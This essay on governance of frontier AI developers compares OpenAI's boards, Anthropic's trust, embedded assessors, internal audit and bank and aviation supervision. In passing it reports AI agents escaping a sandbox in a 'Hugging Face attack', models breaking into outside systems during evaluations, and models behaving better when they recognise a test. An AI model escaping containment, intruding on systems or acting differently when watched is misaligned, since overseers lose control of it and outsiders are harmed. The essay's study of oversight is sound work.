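In 2023 a single nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day.

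Fan and Nguyen describe how quickly the decision was reversed. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring both men back. On 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, puts the number at more than 700 of about 770. Altman was chief executive again on 22 November, under a new board of three. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

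OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. But it could not stop employees from leaving, and Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company that could do very little.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly replaced Altman and then worked to bring him back. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. She was defending her own decision, but the employees' letter makes her claim plausible.

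The directors had also struggled to find out what the company was doing. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports another warning sign, a release of GPT-4 in India.

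Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors could have used that time to demand regular reports, hire their own adviser or tell employees what worried them. Testimony at the 2026 trial attributed the failed dismissal to bad legal advice, but experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause, as Atkins reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026).

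This does not show that a board would fail if it tried to hold the release of one model. OpenAI's directors removed a popular chief executive with very little public explanation, and employees feared for the company's future. Few people would resign over a two-week delay to repair a fault. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI accepted two formal requests for a delay without objecting is consistent with this, though those requests may have been easy for the company to accept.

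OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit board could do so. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that dismissal now requires a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors. The report relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Elon Musk.

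Nine directors sit on both boards, and Altman is the only employee among them. If those nine make up the company's whole board, six of the other eight would have to agree to remove him, so any three could keep him in office. The Foundation could try replacing some of the company's directors first, but most of the people voting on that would be the same directors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

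Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first it could choose only a few, but the number grew. By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, the trust elected a majority of the board.

According to Fortune's report on the filing, the trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic shares, so a profitable launch does not enrich them as it would an executive with a large shareholding. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This keeps the choice away from management, but like-minded trustees could keep appointing people who agree with them. Qualified candidates are also scarce. Paul Christiano, for example, was one of the trust's first five trustees three years before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

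The trustees must balance the public interest against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's founding documents, which Lévesque quotes, give the company's public benefit as building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. Because of this balancing duty, a trustee could properly accept a somewhat riskier plan for commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI's directors may not do so in a safety decision.

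The seven co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost all matters, but not on the trust's choice of directors. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

Public shareholders will have almost no control over Anthropic, so investors will find it hard to force the company to launch faster or to be more cautious.

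Formally, the directors the trust elects could dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder. They would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board in 2023, because the other founders and much of the staff could leave with him. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI to start a competitor. Before dismissing him, the trustees would need a successor whom employees respected and an explanation they could give in public.

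Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. According to Fortune, the 2026 filing sets no end date for the trust's power but still allows amendments.

If the founders' special share counts in the vote, nobody could use such a procedure to amend the trust against their wishes. If an amendment needed 75% of the votes, the founders would already have 50.1% and would need only about half of the rest. The trust would then be well protected from outside investors but much less protected from the founders, whose company it oversees.

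The table compares the two bodies.

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | Its own directors | The trustees |
| Which company directors does it appoint? | All of them | A majority |
| How close are its members to the company? | Nine of 11 also sit on the company's board | Trustees may not directly hold its shares |
| Does it gain if the company's value rises? | Yes, through a stake of about 26% and possible extra shares | Trustees don't gain through shares of their own |
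| What can it do about one release? | Halt it through the Safety and Security Committee | Refuse to approve certain Risk Reports |

### Replacing directors or holding one model

Suppose Anthropic's trustees hear on 1 June that the company will release a dangerous model on 10 June. To stop the release by changing the board, they would have to agree that the present directors were failing, find replacements who understood the business and elect them. The new directors would then have to meet and order the chief executive to stop the release. By then, customers would probably be using the model. The trustees might also hesitate even if they were fairly sure of the danger, because suddenly replacing directors could be more disruptive than delaying the model.

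OpenAI's committee could tell the company not to release the model. It would not have to show that any director had failed, and nobody would lose a job.

The trust comes close to having this power only when a Risk Report relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models, because the trust must then approve the report.

Choosing directors can still do more for safety than blocking the release of individual models. A board of cautious directors may appoint a cautious chief executive, who then makes hundreds of decisions about evaluations and computing power that no outside body would see. Blocking a release also does little about executives who repeatedly bring forward models that aren't ready. In that case, the company may need new executives or new directors.

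The two powers therefore work best together. Anthropic could let its trustees hold any release for up to 14 days while the board met to discuss their concerns. The time limit would stop the trustees from taking over management of the company. They would also need a few technical advisers of their own, since they can't delay a release if they first learn about it when it is announced.

### The Deployment Safety Board

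OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board with a much narrower job, which was to review new models before release. It had no say over who ran either company, but because it reviewed individual models, it could have caught a problem that directors or trustees would hear about too late. There have been two disputes over whether models went through the board at all.

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to testimony reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The witness, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable safety procedures as its models became more powerful.

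The other dispute concerns Murati's sworn testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). This is one person's recollection, in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a competing AI company. But Murati was the executive in charge of OpenAI's technology, so she was well placed to know the normal procedure.

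Neither partner can easily dictate a joint board's decisions, which makes it look more independent than a committee inside one company. But two companies that want the same launch may not check each other very hard, and Microsoft and OpenAI both stood to profit from new models.

The India release also shows that Microsoft could put the model into its own products once it had a copy, whatever OpenAI's staff expected. An AI company could write into its contracts that no partner may release a model without the review board's recorded approval. It could also keep the model on its own servers until the board approved the release.

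Murati's account points to a different weakness, since a review is easy to avoid if an executive can decide that it isn't needed. The review board should make that decision, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group now does when it is unclear whether its own procedure covers a model. For a routine exemption, a short written request would be enough, and the board could answer within a day. A colleague who heard that the lawyers had agreed to an exemption could then look up whether that was true.

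### Outside ethics boards

A company can also ask a group of outsiders, usually called an ethics board, to review its decisions. These boards vary widely, and the company has to decide what the board is responsible for, whether it is a separate legal body, who sits on it, whether its decisions are binding, and what money and staff it gets.

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that could only advise. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers that could operate in schools. It had not consulted the board about the announcement beforehand, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, amid wide public criticism.

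The members' departure drew attention to their objection but left Axon without a functioning ethics board to review its next product. A right to see every major product before its announcement would have helped the members more than a grander title. So would a rule requiring Axon to wait for their opinion, and neither would have given them a veto.

In 2019 Google announced an outside council on advanced technology, then closed it about a week later after protests over two members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company. A company that picks every member of such a council itself is likely to face this kind of dispute, because critics will see each choice as evidence of what the company wants to hear.

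Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board more protection. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust pays for a separate company that works with the board's members, so Meta does not pay them directly. The members can make binding decisions about individual posts, but they can't replace Meta's directors. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has its main power over directors.

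Persuading a company to accept binding decisions about AI models would be much harder. Meta loses almost nothing when the Oversight Board orders it to restore a photograph, whereas a two-month hold on a leading AI model could cost a developer a large part of a year's revenue. Critics have also accused the Oversight Board of avoiding controversial decisions, and an AI ethics board would face far more pressure to do the same.

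An AI company might reasonably start by giving a separate board power over a small set of decisions, such as the first release of any model that reaches the highest risk threshold in its safety framework. The company could pay several years' funding into a trust in advance, so that it couldn't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the board's budget. Board members would need paid technical staff and access to the model well before the planned launch. They would also need to be available at short notice, which rules out a large board of prominent people who meet four times a year.

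Several developers could share one board. It would depend less on any single company for money, and its staff would learn a lot from comparing how different companies test for the same danger. But competitors would have to trust it with unreleased models and trade secrets, and it would soon face complaints of favouritism if it held back one company's model while approving another's.

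## Internal auditors and outside assessors inside the company

Directors and trustees can act only on dangers they know about, and most of what they know comes from executives. Internal auditors, who answer to the board, and outside assessors embedded in the company can give directors and trustees a second account. Both groups check the safety function but don't run it, and neither normally has the power to hold a release.

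### How internal audit works

A chief audit executive leads the internal auditors. Under the profession's standards, the board or its audit committee approves the executive's appointment and dismissal, and the auditors' plan and budget. Auditors should not examine work they recently did themselves, so if a safety evaluator moved into internal audit, a colleague would have to audit the tests that evaluator ran last year.

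Schuett argues that AI developers need an internal audit team because their directors may not know how large the risks are or how well staff manage them. Auditors could find safety practices that don't work, tell the board about them and receive reports from whistleblowers. But Schuett warns that audits slow people down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that auditors who don't understand the work will miss its problems.

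Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. However, this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. Auditors may also find safety problems harder to detect than accounting fraud, which tends to leave traces in a company's records. An AI company could keep perfect records of a test that fails to measure the danger.

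### An audit of a release process

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels at which auditors could work. The researchers did not test the levels at a real company, so the ratings in the table are their judgements.

| Level | What auditors could check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
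|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do | Quickly, because models and methods of attack change | High |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether release approvals, escalation and overrides work as intended | Slowly | Low |

Suppose auditors examine governance at a company that made twelve releases last year. For each release, they compare the dates of the final test results, the approval and the first customer access. They interview evaluators without their managers in the room. They also ask an engineer to try to release a harmless test model that nobody has approved.

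The auditors find that two models reached customers before anyone had approved the results. They send a draft report to the head of research, who corrects any mistakes in it and says what will change and by when. The audit committee then receives the report with that reply, and the auditors return a few months later to check whether the change was made.

Some useful audits need very little knowledge of AI. By comparing a list of all OpenAI's runs with a list of the monitored ones and asking why some were missing from the second, an auditor could have found that monitors were missing from the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. The auditor would not have needed to predict that agents would escape.

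Timing is a bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. If a fault enters the release process just after an annual audit, the company could release three more major models before the next audit. Companies can audit more often, carry out rapid reviews before important decisions, or use software that checks records continuously. But more frequent audits take up more of the safety team's time.

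Gomez and colleagues favour checking different subjects at different frequencies. A company could have software check every day that each released model has a recorded approval, and have people review the monitoring systems each quarter. It might review the board's committees only once a year, because their rules change less often.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors are less likely to leak secrets but may find it harder to criticise people they work with. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The specialists could see sensitive material in a secure room without taking copies away. Bringing them in would also help with the shortage of auditors who understand advanced AI.

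### OpenAI's pilot with embedded assessors

An outside tester who receives a finished model shortly before its release can't see how the company trained it or used it internally. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research uses this argument to sell its evaluation work, but the dates of the incident support the argument.

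OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
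| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | How models behave internally during training | The models' internal workings, which it analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
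| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests, transcripts and safety cases |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI chose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December.

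Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains how the two organisations will handle disagreements. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and can go to the committee directly if that is not enough. Transluce's public report will list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

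The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Its directors have lacked technical evidence that doesn't come through management, and these findings will provide it.

The public will see less than the committee, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, even though a company's most advanced models are often internal. So if Transluce found that an internal model regularly deceived its users, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

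Apollo Research has a similar agreement on redactions, under which OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but also gives it some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

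According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if OpenAI had 60 days to fix a fault and planned to release the model in 30, customers could use it for a month before hearing about the fault. The assessors could avoid this by requiring the repair period to end before the release.

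### Conflicts of interest in the pilot

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides equipment. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know who is handling its secrets, but it should have to give reasons when it rejects someone. Otherwise it could quietly keep out the toughest critics.

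OpenAI's rules for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Without one, an assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

Goodfire is harder to classify. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contractor's. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but helping OpenAI debug its training is a different job from telling the public whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

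### Criticism of OpenAI's access rules

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to what he promised. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot but also thinks it falls short of the promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' work was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance.

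These limits could hide the kind of warning that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. An assessor reading staff messages might have noticed that one team had seen agents using a message board, but an assessor given only selected test results probably would not have. A worried employee may also not approach an assessor if the assessor first has to tell OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

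Starting small is reasonable when people will see trade secrets, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. However, the limits already affect what assessors can find in the pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo Research might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If that happens, OpenAI should not present the lack of a bad finding as a favourable result.

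### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms on which METR researchers work inside Anthropic. Six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories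 agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

On paper, this access is much closer to an employee's than what OpenAI's pilot offered. The arrangement had an unplanned benefit before the METR team moved in. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth in August, after collecting material requested by METR led them to transcripts the search had missed. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

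Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would exclude an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

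Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, which address some of the worries about publication but don't give METR any authority over a release. The social ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because most people who can evaluate these models know someone who builds them. METR could reduce the problem by assigning people without close friends at the company and by publishing more about the conflicts it finds.

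Payment is another weakness. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that money from a shared fund or a government would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but the managers responsible for this contract may still want Anthropic to renew it.

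### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's risks

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports with varying amounts of access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a report from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had seen some unpublished material and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

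Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They began the review before METR received employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because its safeguards or training were good enough to prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

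Even this limited access was useful. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they were relying on evidence that Anthropic had chosen for its own report, so they could judge whether it supported the argument but not what Anthropic's staff had overlooked.

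Their conclusion would also be of little help with the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, the company needs a new assessment as soon as it trains a more capable one.

METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. This disagreement is more specific than the one in October, but the extra access may not be the only reason, because the two reviews cover different risks.

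The November review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered, about the usual gap between major releases. It could influence Anthropic's next decisions but came too late to affect those made in July. An assessor who is meant to inform a release decision has to give the board a short preliminary opinion before launch, even if the full report takes months.

### Comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. Both see internal documents and talk to staff every day. But governments pay bank supervisors from taxes or from a compulsory charge on banks, so a bank can't end their contract after a critical report.

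Supervisors can also follow up their questions and warnings with orders. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank not to grow beyond its existing size until it improved its management. The bank could keep serving its customers, but the restriction lasted until 2025.

A similar order might bar an AI company from releasing any model more capable than its current ones until it had repaired its monitoring. That would hurt the company much less than closing it, and customers would keep its existing products. METR can't give Anthropic such an order. It can publish a warning, which may embarrass Anthropic or worry its investors, but Anthropic can release the model anyway.

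Bank supervision can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Access and legal authority help only if supervisors are willing to order changes when a bank doesn't act on their warnings.

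### A supervisor who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn embedded evaluators into supervisors. Participating AI companies would pay into a shared fund, which an independent body would use to employ a team inside each company, so no company would set the pay of the people who check it.

A supervisor would take a concern first to a named senior person at the company, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body. Each would have a time limit for replying. The supervisor could then stop an action on a short, published list:

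- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox, which is a closed environment for testing.

The person with this power would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Each company would also publish who held each power, who could override it and whom they would have to tell.

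This proposal addresses the two main weaknesses of the present arrangements, payment by the company and the lack of any power to stop it. It would also be fairly quick to try, because companies could begin with a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that US bank supervision began in a similar way. Before the country had a central bank, an association of New York banks examined members that were the subject of rumours, published its findings and could expel those that failed.

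That association could threaten its members with expulsion, a threat that would currently have less force against AI companies. Members used the association to settle payments with one another, so expulsion caused them immediate trouble and showed everyone they were in difficulty. An AI company that left a shared supervision scheme could keep selling its models the next day. The contract could require a year's notice and let the supervisor keep the power to stop releases during that year, but a determined company would eventually leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the arrangement will need a law to last, and Amodei has since proposed one that would put evaluators inside the leading companies.

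The list of actions also might not have covered the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents got out of the sandbox without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them work outside it. A supervisor would also need the power to pause a run in progress when there are signs that its safeguards have failed. That power would have been useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

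A supervisor might also be too strict, for the same reasons as a safety chief with a veto. A shared body would hold several competitors' secrets, so a leak or a biased decision could do a lot of damage. These are good reasons for a short list of powers and a fast appeal, but not for leaving the decision entirely to the company that profits from the release.

### Credit Suisse and the use of strong powers

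A supervisor can identify problems at a company for years without solving them, as happened at Credit Suisse. The Swiss bank had repeated scandals, and in 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, later reported that it had carried out 108 inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and made 382 demands for action as a result, rating the risk as high or critical in 113 of them.

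FINMA also opened formal proceedings against the bank and restricted some of its business. But customers lost confidence, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged within days for a competitor, UBS, to take it over. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the bank's managers above all, but also criticised FINMA for relaxing some of the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

FINMA's strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence, was difficult to use because the bank was so large that losing its licence could have caused the crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. FINMA also could not fine the bank, and managers could treat another critical letter as normal business. FINMA later asked for the power to impose fines and for rules that would make it easier to hold individual managers responsible.

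A supervisor of AI companies would therefore need powers stronger than sending a letter but milder than closing the company. It could, for example, hold one release, which costs the company money without shutting it down. Deciding in advance when the supervisor must act would also help. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to commit to finishing certain safety reviews before its next major step. A company might, for instance, have to resolve every serious finding from one model before releasing the next, unless the supervisor granted a written exception, so that there would be a record if it kept granting them.

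### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model as safe but had left many of the detailed checks to Boeing's employees.

The FAA has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself. It used to appoint the Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed them. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them, and it was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus.

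A committee of the US House of Representatives later published a Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did this work, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had a warning about its checkers' independence two years before the first crash, although the survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the mistakes in the software.

Some of the FAA engineers who worked on the certification also had outdated information. They did not know that Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, and had assessed a version that could move the aircraft's tail much less than the final one.

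Assessors at an AI company could easily have the same problem. Suppose they examine a model in March, engineers train it further in April, and the company releases it in May with a statement that outsiders have assessed it. The company should have to tell the assessors about every significant change made after their tests and let them decide whether to repeat any of the tests. It should also specify in its public statement which version they examined.

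METR's and Transluce's staff work for their own organisations, so they depend less on the developer than Boeing's checkers did on Boeing. But some of their evidence comes from tests that the developer's employees designed and ran. Transluce's pilot is useful partly because it examines whether those tests work. An assessor who only read the results would rely on the developer's employees, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's.

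The crashes don't show that a regulator should never use a manufacturer's engineers. Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated this work, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work and to assign them advisers from its staff. It also prohibited managers from interfering with those employees' work. An AI company could give its evaluators similar protection by letting an outside supervisor approve their appointment and speak to them privately.

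## Written commitments and laws that keep the structure in place

A company that creates a safety function can usually abolish it. According to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team in July 2026 as part of streamlining before a public share sale. Neither that report nor OpenAI's denial mentions anybody outside management who had to agree to the change.

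Executives can also weaken a safety function without closing it, by leaving its top post empty, exempting internal models from review, or changing "will" to "may" in the company's safety framework. Written commitments make such changes easier to notice, and a law can penalise them.

### What developers have put in writing

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when METR compared them. All twelve described some kind of accountability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

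Those counts show only whether a framework mentions a subject. In a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the strength of the commitments in each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

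The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%, while Google DeepMind scored 12%. The median for having an executive risk officer was 0%, because most of the frameworks didn't mention one. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

A company that copied the best practice documented by any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 75% on governance. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, where the whole industry is still working out what to do. A developer could therefore take most of the improvements in governance from its competitors' documents, without waiting for a scientific advance.

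The study scores only companies' documents, so a company that broke its promises could still score well. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

SaferAI is also not completely neutral. Its criteria come from a risk management framework that its researchers helped to write, and it contributed to G42's framework, which came second on governance. But this hardly affects the zero scores, because anyone can check whether a document mentions an internal auditor.

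Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI's score is for its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI has since added a second framework, and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

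### How a commitment can weaken

A developer can revise a voluntary framework at any time. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific limits on what a model could do. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published the next month, left them out. xAI may have had a good technical reason, but without a published explanation outsiders can't tell whether the change improved or weakened the framework.

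OpenAI published a list of changes with its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. One change made safety drills a lower priority because the company preferred to test its models continuously. The list lets readers see what OpenAI gave up and judge its reason.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older document. The two differ on who decides and what they cover.

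| Question | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Names nobody, and refers readers to the older framework |
| What does the Safety Advisory Group do? | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough | Makes recommendations that inform the written case for accepting a risk, "as available and appropriate" |
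| Which models does it cover? | Models that might reach a threshold, including major agents that only staff use | Released models, and internal ones in some cases where they might get around oversight |
| Which dangers does it cover? | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| How large is a severe harm? | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
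| What happens at the highest level of capability? | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. That is fair on decision-making, internal models and the duty to halt. But the newer framework covers more dangers and much smaller harms, and OpenAI must publicly explain material changes to it.

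When it published the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the newer framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. In the newer framework, OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

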